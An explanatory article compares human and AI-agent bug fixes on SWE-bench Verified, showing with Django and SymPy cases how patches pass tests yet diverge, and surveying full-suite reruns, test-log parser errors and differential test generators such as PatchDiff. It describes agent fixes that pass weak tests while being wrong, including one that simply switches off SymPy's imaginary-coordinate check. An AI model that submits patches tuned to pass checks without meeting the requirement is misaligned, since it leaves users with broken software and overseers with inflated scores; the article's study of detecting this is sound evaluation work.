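# Human-Written and Model-Written Bug Fixes: What Comparing Them Reveals About Errors That Tests Miss

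## Why a fix can pass its tests and still be wrong

A bug is a fault in a program's code that makes the program do something other than what its developers or users require. A patch, or fix, is an edit meant to remove the bug. People used to write nearly all patches, but large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, now write many of them. The model usually works inside an agent, a program that lets it open files, change them and run commands until it has a patch to submit. Researchers often give these agents bugs that a person has already fixed, so anyone can run the human fix and the model fix on the same input and compare the results. Many model fixes pass every test in use but behave differently from the human fix, and some of those are wrong.

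A patch goes through two automatic checks before it reaches users. The first is the compiler, which translates source code into a form that a machine can run and rejects code that breaks the rules of the language. How much it catches depends on the language. A C++ compiler usually rejects a program that passes a number to a function that takes text. Python, the language of most of the projects in this research, checks little more than the code's grammar before running it, so the same mistake shows up only when the faulty line runs with a bad value.

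The other check is the test suite. A test is a short piece of code that runs part of the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Suites tend to grow gradually, as somebody fixes a bug and adds a test or two for it.

### How an accepted fix becomes a graded task

Much of the evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks taken from a larger set, SWE-bench, which was built from real changes to Python projects. In *SWE-bench* (2023), Carlos Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes that a project's maintainers review and may merge) from 12 popular projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue (a bug report or a request for a change) and also altered the project's test files. They then ran the tests on the code before and after each change and kept only the pull requests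 that made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) gives a compact notation for what each task contains: the issue text *I*, the state of the project before the change *R*, the human fix *X\**, and the reference tests *T\**. (Papers call *X\** the gold, golden, oracle or reference patch.) The agent receives *I* and *R* and produces a patch of its own. The grading program applies that patch to *R*, adds the test files from the original pull request, and runs them. Two groups of tests count:

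- Fail-to-pass tests fail on *R* and pass once *X\** is in place. They stand for the problem in the issue.
- Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after *X\**. They guard against a patch that breaks something else.

A patch must pass every test in both groups, and the agent never sees these tests. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) point out in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* that the grading program runs only the test files that the pull request changed, so a project's other tests don't affect the result.

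The Verified subset came a year later. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 of the original tasks. Three of them rated each task from 0 to 3 on whether the issue text was too vague to work from, and again on whether the fail-to-pass tests would reject valid solutions. A 2 or 3 on either question from any one of the three removed the task. The screening removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI drew the final 500 from the rest.

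Both scores concern whether the task is fair to whoever is solving it, not whether the tests are too easy. A developer who noticed that a wrong patch could pass could mention it in a free-text box but had no score for it. "Verified" therefore means that a competent solver has a fair chance of passing, not that anyone systematically checked whether a wrong fix would fail.

### One task: django-10973

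Django is a Python framework for building websites. Its `dbshell` command opens the command-line program for the site's database, which is `psql` if the site uses PostgreSQL. Until 2019, Django gave `psql` the database password by writing it to a temporary file. In *Use subprocess.run and PGPASSWORD for client in postgres backend*, Bowring proposed the simpler approach of starting `psql` with `subprocess.run`, a standard Python function for launching other programs, and passing the password in an environment variable named `PGPASSWORD`. An environment variable is a named piece of text that a program receives when it starts. Django's maintainers filed the proposal as a cleanup rather than a bug, and SWE-bench includes both kinds of task.

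The change that Django merged, Django's *Fixed #30173 -- Simplified db.backends.postgresql.client*, has these lines at its centre:

```python
subprocess_env = os.environ.copy()
if passwd:
    subprocess_env['PGPASSWORD'] = str(passwd)
```

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, examined patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard at the end of 2025. The top agent at that time, TRAE running ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-Code model, had solved 78.8% of the tasks by the benchmark's own count. Its patch for django-10973 has this in the same place:

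```python
env = os.environ.copy()
if passwd:
    env['PGPASSWORD'] = passwd
```

Apart from a variable name, the only difference is `str()`, which converts a value to text. It has no effect if the password is already text, but it is needed if a site's owner has typed the password into the settings as a bare number, such as `12345` without quotation marks. According to Python's documentation, the environment must map text to text (or, on Unix-like systems, bytes to bytes). Without `str()`, the integer causes `subprocess.run` to raise an error, and `psql` never starts.

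Django's test, shortened to the part that concerns the password, amounts to this:

```python
def test_basic(self):
    args, pgpassword = self._run_it({'password': 'somepassword', ...})
    self.assertEqual(pgpassword, 'somepassword')
```

Both fixes pass this check and the file's other password checks, which also use text (`some:password` and `sésame`). Yu and colleagues found 25 model-written fixes that leave out the conversion and pass the whole original test suite.

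Separating the two fixes takes one changed value. A test in the same style could read:

```python
def test_integer_password(self):
    args, pgpassword = self._run_it({'database': 'dbname', 'password': 12345})
    self.assertEqual(pgpassword, '12345')
```

The human fix produces the text `'12345'` and passes. The model fix produces the number `12345` and fails, because the two are not equal in Python. A distinguishing test is one that passes under one of two fixes and fails under the other, and the difference in behaviour it exposes is called a divergence.

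The assertion in that last line is necessary because Django's test never calls the real `subprocess.run`. A test machine may have no database to connect to, so the helper `_run_it` replaces that function with a stand-in that records what it receives and then returns. The real function rejects integers, but the stand-in accepts anything. A test that supplied an integer and checked only that nothing crashed would therefore have passed under both fixes.

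Measuring coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during testing, would not have helped either, because every line of the model fix quoted above runs during `test_basic`. Django-10973 is an example of what Yu and colleagues call a semantic blind spot, where tests reach the changed code but pass despite a faulty result. They distinguish this from a coverage gap, where no test reaches the changed code.

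### Passing, correct and overfitted

A passing fix is a patch that passes the tests used to judge it, whether or not it is right. The research literature mostly calls this a "plausible patch". A correct fix does what the project requires on untested inputs as well as tested ones, though the literature agrees less on how to define this term. *ComPass* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) defines a correct patch as one equivalent in meaning to the fix the developer intended. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) defines correctness by the software's requirements, so a correct patch may differ from the developer's. The requirement-based definition is better because a developer's patch contains many choices that nobody required, and another patch should not count as wrong for making different ones.

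A patch overfits when it passes the tests used to judge it but doesn't meet the requirement those tests were meant to check. The term comes from machine learning, where a model can match its training examples closely but do badly on new ones.

Patches that pass their tests but are still wrong became a central worry in program repair in 2015, well before language models wrote patches. GenProg, the best-known repair tool of the time, edited C programs by a guided random search and kept the edits that passed the tests. Its makers had reported fixes for 55 of 105 bugs. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) reran its 414 patches. Only 110 gave the right output on the test inputs, and only five were correct. The others had passed largely because some test scripts checked only whether the program exited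 without an error code. Of the 110, 104 amounted to deleting a piece of the program; patches for one bug in the image library libtiff removed a faulty safety check altogether and so reopened a known security hole. Qi and colleagues also compared the patches with the developers' own and found that the ones they had judged correct generally behaved as the developers' did. In the same year, *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues) measured overfitting, where a patch passes the tests used to create it but fails others, under controlled conditions. The study used 998 buggy versions of six small C programs by students, each with the student's eventual fix and two independently made test suites. Smith and colleagues gave GenProg and a similar tool, TrpAutoRepair, the instructor's suite and withheld the other. The median patch from each tool passed all of the instructor's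 suite and 75% of the withheld suite. Patches overfitted less when the suite used to create them covered more of the program.

Language models then took over the writing of patches, and the tasks grew from small programs and single functions to whole projects with thousands of files. SWE-bench made that setting standard, and *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) lists successors that extend it to other programming languages, visual material and longer tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and the best score had reached 80.9% by February 2026. That month, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* announced that the company would stop reporting scores on the benchmark, partly because its tests rejected correct fixes. GenProg searched for patches using the same tests that were later used to evaluate them, so it could exploit gaps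 in those tests. An agent on SWE-bench Verified works without the grading tests, though it often writes and runs its own, and a wrong patch may pass because no test covers the case it gets wrong. Researchers call both problems "overfitting". Wu and colleagues recommend that every evaluation record which tests guided the search and which were used only at the end, and I think they are right because that record would distinguish the two problems.

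### Why more tests do not settle the question

Writing more tests catches more errors, but it cannot establish that a patch is correct, because a test suite is finite and the possible inputs to a program are, for practical purposes, infinite. There are 26⁸, or about 209 billion, passwords of exactly eight lower-case letters, and a machine running a thousand tests a second would need more than six years to try them all. That would still leave untested any passwords with numbers or accented letters, longer passwords, and every combination of a password with a user name, host and port.

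For any finite test suite, someone can write a patch that passes every test and fails on all other inputs. A patch that set `PGPASSWORD` only when the password was `somepassword`, `some:password` or `sésame` would pass Django's tests and be useless to anyone with a different password. No sensible programmer or model would submit it, but it shows that concluding a patch works because it passes its tests always requires an assumption from outside the tests, that the program treats similar inputs alike. Testers rely on this assumption when they divide inputs into classes and try one or two from each. The tests for django-10973 tried three text passwords but no numeric ones.

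Could a program skip the testing and prove that the model fix and the human fix always behave the same? Sometimes it can. For two short functions without loops, software can often settle the matter outright. But no procedure can do it for every pair of programs, and the reason is an old result in logic. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Now suppose someone had a procedure *E* that decided whether any two programs are equivalent. Take any program *P* and any input *x*, and build two more programs:

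- *A* ignores its own input, runs *P* on *x*, and then outputs 0.
- *B* ignores its own input and outputs 0 at once.

If *P* stops on *x*, *A* always outputs 0, as *B* does; otherwise *A* never outputs anything. The two programs are therefore equivalent only if *P* stops on *x*. This means we could use *E* to determine whether *P* stops on *x*, which Turing showed no procedure can do in general. So *E* cannot exist, and mathematicians call program equivalence undecidable.

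The proof assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has finite memory, so in principle one could check equivalence by enumerating every state the machine can be in, but there are far too many states to do this for ordinary software. Two correct patches also don't have to be equivalent. They can differ on inputs that nobody cares about, so proving that two patches differ would not show whether either one is wrong.

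### What the human fix adds

Every test needs an expected result, and researchers call the difficulty of supplying one the oracle problem. It limits automatic testing more than the computing time needed to run tests does. A program can generate a million inputs for Django overnight, but it has no built-in way to determine what Django should do with them. The human fix makes expected results easy to get. For example, running it with the number 12345 as the password shows that `PGPASSWORD` should contain the text `'12345'`. The same method works for any other input that can be run, including inputs that neither the developer nor the model considered.

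Pairing also holds the bug constant. If the human patches came from one project and the model patches from another, a difference in error rates could be due to one project having harder bugs. Here both patches start from the same code and address the same issue, so when they behave differently on the same input in the same environment, the difference comes from the patches.

However, the method works only on bugs that somebody has already fixed, and a public fix may have been in a model's training data. OpenAI warned in 2024 that such contamination was likely for SWE-bench. Wu and colleagues rightly treat contamination as a separate problem from overfitting, in which a wrong fix passes weak tests, because either can occur without the other.

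The human fix is good evidence of what the project wanted, because maintainers reviewed and accepted it, but it is not a specification, meaning a statement of what the software must do. Its author may have made a mistake (Smith and colleagues found that novice programmers also overfit to tests). It also contains incidental choices. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which 45 of 177 patches judged correct differed in their text from the developer's patch, and some of them changed a different place in the code. Wang and colleagues therefore treat a patch that diverges from the human fix as incorrect only if its behaviour violates what the project expects, which someone has to establish separately.

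It is debatable whether the model fixes for Django-10973 are wrong. Yu and colleagues count all 25 as errors because `subprocess.run` needs text and the patches do not guarantee that the password is text. But Bowring's proposal does not mention non-text passwords. The code that Django replaced called `.replace` on the password, a method that Python integers lack, so a numeric password would have crashed `dbshell` before the change too, and the model fix breaks nothing that used to work. The human fix does handle numbers, and Django kept the conversion, which is still in the version 5.2 alpha on pypi-browser, a site for reading the code of published Python packages. It is hard to tell whether the author meant to support numeric passwords, because the same function also wraps the port number in `str()` and the conversion may just be habit. The 25 patches differ from the human fix, but calling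 them errors means assuming a requirement that the ticket never stated, and a maintainer could reasonably decline to assume it.

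## Running all of a project's tests and checking the test records

The easiest way to compare a model fix with a human fix is to run the project's existing tests. Developers have already written them and decided what each should expect, so the comparison takes only computing time. SWE-bench Verified skips most of this evidence because it runs only the test files that the pull request changed. Those files usually cover the code that the developer edited. A model may fix the same bug in a different function, or change more than the developer did, and the tests for the code it affected may be in files that SWE-bench Verified doesn't run.

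Wang and colleagues measured the effect of this omission on all 877 passing fixes that three agents from 2024 had produced on SWE-bench Verified. They ran every test file in the repository with the model fix and again with the human fix. A model fix failed the comparison if at least one test failed with it but passed with the human fix. Tests that failed with both fixes didn't count, since the model fix was unlikely to have caused those failures.

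Two kinds of false alarm remained. The first comes from flaky tests, which pass on some runs and fail on others with the same code. *SWT-Bench* (2024), a benchmark built from the same Python projects, found Django tests in which web requests sometimes returned a server error for reasons unrelated to the patch, and tests in the algebra library SymPy that were slow enough to time out. Wang and colleagues reran each suspicious test 20 times with the human fix to filter out the flaky ones. This catches most of them, but a test that fails at random on one run in 20 still has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of passing all 20 times. Such a test would count against a model fix only if it also failed in the first comparison, so flaky tests probably explain few of the failures. Rerunning the tests with the model fix as well would have removed the doubt.

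The other false alarms came from tests of coding style, such as a check for stray spaces at the ends of lines. Wang and colleagues excluded patches that failed only these tests. Stray spaces don't change how the program behaves, though a maintainer would want them removed.

### What the full rerun found

| Agent | Passing fixes | Fail the full rerun | Reported score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
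| CodeStory | 311 | 26 (8.4%) | 62.2% | 57.0% |
| LearnByInteract | 301 | 23 (7.6%) | 60.2% | 55.6% |
| OpenHands | 265 | 19 (7.2%) | 53.0% | 49.2% |

In total, 68 of the 877 fixes that had passed failed when all of the project's tests were run. Wang and colleagues count all 68 as incorrect, which is probably right for most of them. A developer chose the result each test expects, and the human fix produces it. That is better evidence of what the developers want than the human fix's behaviour alone. A few of the 68 could be acceptable, because developers sometimes write tests that require an incidental detail, such as the exact wording of an error message.

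A large project can have thousands of tests, so running them all takes time. *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (Chen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that uses a language model to predict which functions an issue concerns, then keeps a small set of tests that run them. The selected sets were on average more than 1,000 times smaller than the full suites, and they reached 71% of the faulty lines that the full suites reached. Such a small set is useful to an agent that needs quick feedback while it works, but it is less suitable for a final comparison, because the failures that Wang and colleagues found came from tests outside the files that seemed relevant.

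Some newer benchmarks use the full suite from the start. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), which covers seven programming languages, and *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) both run it when building each task. *SWE-rebench V2* also runs each task three times and drops any whose results change. Three runs catch fewer inconsistent tests than 20 would. The test that fails once in 20 runs would give the same result all three times about 86% of the time.

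Newer agents also break existing tests. *TensorBench* (2026) tested agents on a framework for tensor computation (arithmetic on large arrays of numbers) and found that 16.1% of Claude 4.7's patches broke at least one existing test, down from 27.1% for Claude 4.6. For OpenAI's Codex, the share rose from 28.1% in version 5.3 to 36.7% in version 5.4, then fell to 23.6% in version 5.5, even though each version solved more tasks than the last. These figures don't show a rise since 2024, because they cover all the patches that could be applied to the code, including failed attempts, whereas Wang and colleagues started with patches that had already passed the benchmark's tests.

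### An encoder that its decoder cannot read: django-13279

One of CodeStory's 26 failures shows how a patch can fail because of code it doesn't change. A session is the information a website keeps about a visitor between page loads, such as who has logged in, and Django stores it as encoded text. Version 3.1 changed the format of that text, and Django (2020) recorded the resulting bug in ticket #31864, *Session data cannot be decoded during the transition to Django 3.1*. Large sites often upgrade one server at a time, so servers on the old and new versions may share sessions for a while. Setting `DEFAULT_HASHING_ALGORITHM` to `'sha1'` was meant to help with this, but the upgraded servers still wrote sessions in the new format. The ticket suggested that they use the old encoder with that setting, and Django merged a fix the same day.

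The old encoder, which Django still publishes in its documentation, works in three steps:

1. It turns the session into a string of bytes.
2. It computes a keyed hash of those bytes, a short fingerprint that nobody can forge without the site's secret key.
3. It joins the hash and the data with a colon and converts the result to base64, which represents arbitrary bytes as plain text.

The new encoder instead passes the session to Django's general signing function with compression turned on, as Debian's *base.py*, a copy of the later code, shows. Version 3.1 could still read old sessions. An error report on Django's bug tracker shows the new decoder falling back on a function called `_legacy_decode`, which starts by decoding the base64. A decoder for the old format then has to split the result at the colon, recompute the hash, check that the two hashes match and rebuild the session.

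An old-format encoder is useful only if it matches the old-format decoder in every detail, including the order of the parts and the key used for the hash. CodeStory's patch included its own version of the old encoder. The patch passed the tests in the files that the pull request had changed, but failed another developer test that used `_legacy_decode`. Wang and colleagues conclude that the patch's encoder doesn't match the existing decoder. If so, the patch also fails to solve the ticket's problem, because servers on the old version expect the format that this decoder reads.

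### When the record of a test is wrong

The rerun assumes that every test recorded as passing did pass. This assumption has caused trouble in program repair before. Wu and colleagues point out that in the GenProg experiments on the PHP language, the patched PHP interpreter helped determine whether its own tests passed.

SWE-bench depends on a humbler piece of software. It saves what a project's tests print on the screen and uses a parser, a short program specific to each project, to pick out the name and result of each test. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, found that the parsers misread many tests. In django-13710, for instance, the output for one test ran over two lines:

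```
test_immutable_content_type (admin_inlines.tests.TestInlineAdminForm)
Regression for #9362 ... ok
```

The parser took whatever came before "... ok" as the test's name, so the benchmark listed a pass-to-pass test called "Regression for #9362" that doesn't exist. In another task, django-15278, the parser misread 55 of the pass-to-pass tests.

Real failures can be hidden when the parser misreads test names. If it files results by description and two tests share a description, the second result overwrites the first, so a pass can replace a failure. If the parser misses a test, that test never gets onto the benchmark's lists, and the benchmark won't detect a patch that breaks it.

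Yu, Zhu and colleagues' repaired parser for Django keeps earlier lines of output in a queue. When the text before "... ok" isn't in the form of a Django test name, the parser searches back through the queue for a line that is. Rebuilding the lists of tests with the improved parser changed 271 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 164 of the 300 in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of fairly self-contained bug fixes. When the team regraded the agents' patches, 79 patches previously recorded as passing on Verified failed, as did 64 on Lite. The two sets share some tasks, as Wu and colleagues note, so adding the figures could count some errors twice.

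More than half of the task records contained errors, but few verdicts changed. The 79 patches on Verified whose verdicts changed came from a leaderboard of 45 agents, or fewer than two per agent. By comparison, each of Wang and colleagues' three agents lost about 23 passes to the test files that SWE-bench left out. Those three were strong agents with more passes to lose, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the missing files were a bigger problem than the errors in the records.

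Test names can also go out of date. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) describes a home-made SWE-bench grading program built on pytest, a common tool for running Python tests. When pytest runs one test on several inputs, it generates a name for each, and on seven tasks these names no longer matched SWE-bench's records. Nine more tasks went wrong because Django and SymPy don't use pytest as their test runner. The project dropped both from its evaluation and admitted only replacement tasks on which the human fix passed. Wu and colleagues recommend keeping the name and result of every test along with the full logs, so that a reader can tell a skipped test or a parsing error from a real pass.

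### Exact copies of the human fix

Yu, Zhu and colleagues looked for false acceptances, in which a check passes a wrong patch. False rejections, in which a check fails a correct patch, are harder to spot because finding one requires both a patch known to be correct and a record that it failed. Nafis (2026), in *Decided or Open?*, found such patches among model-written fixes, because language models often reproduce the human fix exactly. An exact copy should get the same result as the original, so if the human fix passes and the copy is recorded as failing, the error is in the harness, the software that applies patches, runs tests and stores the results.

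The argument holds only if the whole human fix lay inside the code that the model rewrote, the surrounding code was complete and in the right version, and the tests were fair to the human fix. In the data that Nafis used, each model rewrote a single method (a named block of code), so if the human fix reached outside that method, a copy would contain only part of the repair. Nafis dropped those bugs and compared the code token by token, ignoring comments and spacing.

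The data came from the published results of RepairLLaMA, a small language model adapted for program repair, which also cover GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and several other models. The bugs came from Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs with human fixes and tests. The archive wrongly recorded 201 of 1,871 exact copies (10.7%) as failing. On the 51 bugs for which both GPT-4 and RepairLLaMA had produced copies, it recorded failures for 33.5% of GPT-4's copies and 2.5% of RepairLLaMA's. Because some bugs had many more copies than others, Nafis also weighted each bug equally, and GPT-4's rate was still 27.5 percentage points higher (95% interval 18.2 to 37.5).

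These models are old now, but the check measures the harness rather than the models. Most of the false failures were recorded as compiler errors, including 82 of GPT-4's 88. The projects were not generally broken, since in 101 of the 107 cases where a model had a failing copy, other patches by the same model for the same bug compiled. Nafis also reran 80 recorded failures, this time treating patches as copies if they differed from the human fix only in local names or annotations. Of the 71 that gave a clear result, 68 passed. The rerun used a newer version of Java and only the tests that expose each bug, so it doesn't show what went wrong the first time.

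Nafis then sampled 160 other failures from the five model set-ups with the highest error rates on copies. Of these, 147 failed again, 5 passed and 8 gave no clear result. So few false failures are consistent with a harness that rejects a third of GPT-4's correct copies, because most patches in the archive are wrong and would fail under any harness. If a model writes 100 correct patches and 900 wrong ones, and the harness rejects 33 of the correct ones, the archive holds 933 failures, of which 33 are false. That is 3.5%, close to the 3.3% that Nafis found among the clear results.

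Model patches identical to the human fix may not be typical of correct patches, so their failure rate is only a rough guide to how often the harness rejects a correct fix written another way. The check can't be run on a model that never reproduces the human fix. It could also be used on Python agents. Wang and colleagues found 15 patches identical to the human fix among 133 passing fixes from SWE-bench Verified, but finding false rejections would require looking for identical patches among the recorded failures.

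### Behaviour that no developer tested

Even a full rerun with accurate records covers only the cases that developers thought to test, which in django-10973 did not include numeric passwords. Wang and colleagues then generated new tests with a tool called PatchDiff and found divergences in 260 of the 877 passing fixes. Of those 260, 215 had passed the full rerun. Many of the differences may be harmless, but Wang and colleagues examined a sample by hand and judged 22 patches to be wrong, 11 of which had passed every developer test.

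## Generating tests that separate two fixes

PatchDiff is a form of differential testing, which means running two or more programs on the same input and comparing their behavior. *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes how engineers at Digital Equipment Corporation tested C compilers this way. They generated thousands of random C programs, ran each one through several compilers, and examined the cases where the results differed. Because they compared the compilers with each other, they didn't have to work out the correct output of each program beforehand.

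McKeeman compared compilers without treating any of them as the correct one, so a disagreement showed only that one of them might be wrong. When a tester compares two fixes for a bug, the human fix supplies the expected result, so the tester can directly examine what the model fix does differently.

The comparison also needs a rule for what counts as a difference. Hu, Cadar and Pradel (2026), in *DiffTestGen*, give one that covers most cases. Two versions of a program differ on a test if:

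- only one of them raises an error,
- both raise errors, but of different types, or
- neither raises an error, but their outputs differ.

It is hard to find an input on which the two fixes behave differently. McKeeman's team learned that random characters make poor tests for a compiler, because it rejects them immediately and most of its code never runs. They built successively better generators, the last of which produced programs like those people write. Python projects pose the same problem, because a call with random arguments will often fail in the first few lines, whichever fix is in place.

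### Two earlier tools for Java

Researchers used differential testing on machine-made patches before language models wrote most of them. *Identifying Test-Suite-Overfitted Patches through Test Case Generation* (Xin and Reiss, 2017) presented a tool for this called DiffTGen. One of its examples is a Java method that turns words such as "yes" and "true" into a truth value. The method crashed on "tru" because a missing `return` let three-letter words continue into the code for four-letter words, which looks for a fourth letter. The developers added the `return`. The repair tool Nopol instead replaced a check for a capital Y at the start of the word with `str != null`, which is always true at that point. With this patch, any three-letter word ending in "es" counted as "yes". The patch still passed the project's tests, since "tru" doesn't end in "es".

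DiffTGen took about four minutes to find an input, "@es", that exposes an error in the patch. It first added to the program a dummy statement that runs only when the old and new conditions give different results. It then ran EvoSuite, a Java test generator that evolves its tests to reach more of the code, with the dummy statement as the goal. For "@es", the buggy program and the human fix both returned false, but the patched program returned true, so the patch had broken something that used to work.

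Xin and Reiss tried DiffTGen on 89 patches. They had judged 10 of these correct because they plainly matched the human fixes, and DiffTGen produced a test exposing a mistake in 39 of the other 79. Nobody had established that all 79 were wrong, so 39 out of 79 is not a detection rate. For 17 of the 89 patches, EvoSuite never ran the changed code. For another 11 it ran the code but found no difference between the buggy and patched programs, and for 22 it found a difference that revealed no mistake or that DiffTGen couldn't judge. Thirty one-minute searches exposed the 39 patches, while a single 30-minute search exposed only 27.

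*Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (Ye, Martinez and Monperrus, 2019) evaluated a simpler procedure called random testing with ground truth (RGT). RGT generates tests that record how the program behaves with the human fix, then runs them on the program with the other patch. The study used 638 patches from 14 repair tools, 381 of which earlier researchers had labelled by hand as overfitting. RGT caught 274 of the 381 (72%), and DiffTGen caught 143.

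Part of the gap comes from crashes and other errors. RGT counts these as differences, but DiffTGen mostly can't use them because it compares output values. DiffTGen also starts by looking for inputs on which the patched program differs from the buggy one, so it misses any input on which the patch leaves the bug in place. RGT compares the patched program directly with the human fix. RGT's EvoSuite searches also ran longer, for 100 seconds each compared with DiffTGen's 60, and Wu and colleagues point out that the experiment doesn't show how much each of these differences contributed.

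RGT also raised alarms on 16 of the 257 patches that researchers had labelled correct, and ten of those alarms were right. Two of the ten were for the same bug, where the repair tool CapGen had inserted the same statement as the developer, but one or two lines too early, outside the `if` block where it belonged. The program ran out of memory on ten generated inputs. A reviewer could easily miss the mistake because the inserted line itself is correct.

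RGT worked best when its tests reached most of the code. Test suites that exposed an overfitting patch covered 84% of the branches in the buggy class on average, compared with 51% for suites that exposed nothing. RGT did badly on Closure, a compiler for JavaScript, where it caught only 9 of 37 overfitting patches. Closure needs complicated inputs, and most of its methods are private, meaning that outside code can't call them directly. The projects in SWE-bench Verified pose similar obstacles. Much of Django, for example, can't be usefully tested until the test has set up a database.

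### How PatchDiff works

Wang and colleagues used a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, to generate test inputs. Most of PatchDiff prepares the model's instructions and checks the tests it writes.

1. PatchDiff drops every model fix that is identical to the human fix apart from comments. Two identical fixes cannot behave differently, so any test that seemed to separate them would be a false alarm.
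2. It runs the project's tests under each fix and records the chain of calls from each test to each function that a patch modified. If a test calls `f`, `f` calls `g`, and `g` calls the modified function `h`, then `f` becomes a target for new tests. Developers test `f` directly and usually have definite expectations of it. A test aimed at `h` could pass in values that `h` never receives in practice.
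3. It keeps at most ten targets, preferring those with the shortest chains to the modified code. This limits the cost, and with a short chain the model can more easily work out how a change in `h` shows up in `f`.
4. It collects the files that contain the target, the modified functions and the functions in between, and deletes all the other functions from them. The model sees this code as it stood before either patch, with comments marking where existing tests call the target. Whole files would bury the relevant code, but bare functions would leave out details such as the class they belong to.
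5. It gives the model both fixes, the trimmed code and an example chain of calls from each version. The model has to reason about how each fix affects the target, then write a test file that passes under one fix and fails under the other. PatchDiff requests ten answers per target, so one bad guess about the input doesn't end the search.
6. If a file fails to separate the fixes and some of its tests fail under both, PatchDiff returns it to the model with the results from the human fix. The model gets two rounds to correct it. This saves tests that had a good input but faulty set-up code or a wrong expected value.
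7. It traces the calls made by each separating test and discards the test if it enters the project's code through any function other than a target. Models don't always follow instructions, and a test that reaches into the program's internals may expose a difference that no user would ever meet.
8. It runs each remaining test 20 times under each fix to remove flaky ones. A test survives if it passes all 20 times under one fix and fails at least once under the other.

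The last rule can let flaky tests through. A test that fails at random on one run in 20, whichever fix is in place, has a 46% chance of passing all 20 runs under exactly one fix and so being kept. It reaches this stage only if it has already separated the fixes by luck on an earlier run, which happens about one time in ten. Few such tests will be kept, but PatchDiff can generate 100 files for a single patch. Requiring a test to fail all 20 runs under the other fix would exclude nearly all of them, but it would also miss real faults that show up only on some runs. Flakiness is probably not a large problem here, since Ye and colleagues had to discard between 2% and 3% of their generated Java tests when they checked them.

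### A check switched off: sympy-22714

SymPy is a Python library for algebra. It normally simplifies expressions as it builds them, but a user can turn this off with `evaluate(False)`. The report behind sympy-22714 came from a user who had done so and then tried to create the point (1, 2). SymPy refused, with the message "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted", although neither coordinate was imaginary. The error came from this check:

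```python
if any(a.is_number and im(a) for a in coords):
    ...  # stop with the error message above
```

The function `im` returns the imaginary part of a number. For the number 1 that is zero, which Python treats as false, so the check normally accepts the point. With simplification off, `im(1)` remains an expression, which Python treats as true, so the check rejects every point with numeric coordinates.

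The human fix replaces `im(a)` in the condition with `im(a).is_zero is False`, so the check no longer depends on simplification. CodeStory's fix keeps the faulty condition and wraps the whole check in `if evaluate:`, so SymPy skips it when simplification is off.

Both fixes let the user create the point (1, 2), and both pass the benchmark's tests. To tell from the code alone whether CodeStory's version is acceptable, a reviewer has to find out what `im` and `is_zero` do elsewhere in SymPy. PatchDiff's test needs only one line of real work, in which `I` is SymPy's name for the imaginary unit:

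```python
point = Point2D(I, 1, evaluate=False)
```

This line correctly raises the error with the human fix, but with the model fix it creates a point that SymPy is supposed to forbid. This case is clearer than django-10973, where the model fix broke nothing that had worked before, because here the model fix disables SymPy's check against imaginary coordinates whenever simplification is off.

A test containing only that line would pass under the wrong fix and fail under the right one. PatchDiff accepts tests that fail under either fix, as long as they pass under the other, because its purpose is to find a difference. Developers would have to rewrite this test to expect the error before adding it to their project's suite.

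### How many fixes diverged

| Agent | Passing fixes | Diverge from the human fix | Diverge but pass the full rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeStory | 311 | 91 (29.3%) | 74 |
| LearnByInteract | 301 | 97 (32.2%) | 81 |
| OpenHands | 265 | 72 (27.2%) | 60 |
| Total | 877 | 260 (29.6%) | 215 |

The projects' own tests therefore missed most of the divergences, even with every test file included. The count covers every difference that a surviving test exposed, harmless or not. Wang and colleagues checked a sample by hand but could not settle most of it.

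These agents date from 2024. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) looked at newer models and found more disagreement. It used two models as judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 66% of passing fixes as functionally inconsistent with the human fix, and GPT-5 mini 62%. Fixes from more recently released models had more of these discrepancies. The judges read the patches but did not run them, so some of the differences may not exist, and the percentages aren't directly comparable with PatchDiff's.

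### Why two other generators found nothing

Wang and colleagues also tried two general-purpose test generators for Python. Pynguin searches for tests that cover more code, much as EvoSuite does for Java, and CoverUp prompts a language model to write such tests. Both need Python 3.10 or later, which only 14.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified support, so the comparison covered 133 passing fixes. PatchDiff separated 56 of them from the human fix, while Pynguin and CoverUp separated none.

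Pynguin's failure to separate any of the fixes reveals almost nothing about its method, because the tool didn't run properly on these projects. It produced tests for only three of the 133 fixes. On 93, it stopped with the same internal error, which Wang and colleagues suspect is a bug in Pynguin itself. PatchDiff succeeded on 48% of the 117 fixes for which it attempted to write tests, and even a tool with that success rate would fail three times in a row about 14% of the time.

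CoverUp produced tests for 40 fixes, but none of the tests separated a model's fix from the human one. CoverUp often couldn't set up the environment a project needs, such as Django's database, and Wang and colleagues withheld the projects' existing tests from it because it supports only one test framework. Still, the result is hard to explain by technical failures alone. Fifteen of the model-written fixes were exact copies of the human fix, which no tool could separate. Even if all 15 were among CoverUp's 40, PatchDiff's success rate would predict about 12 successes in the other 25.

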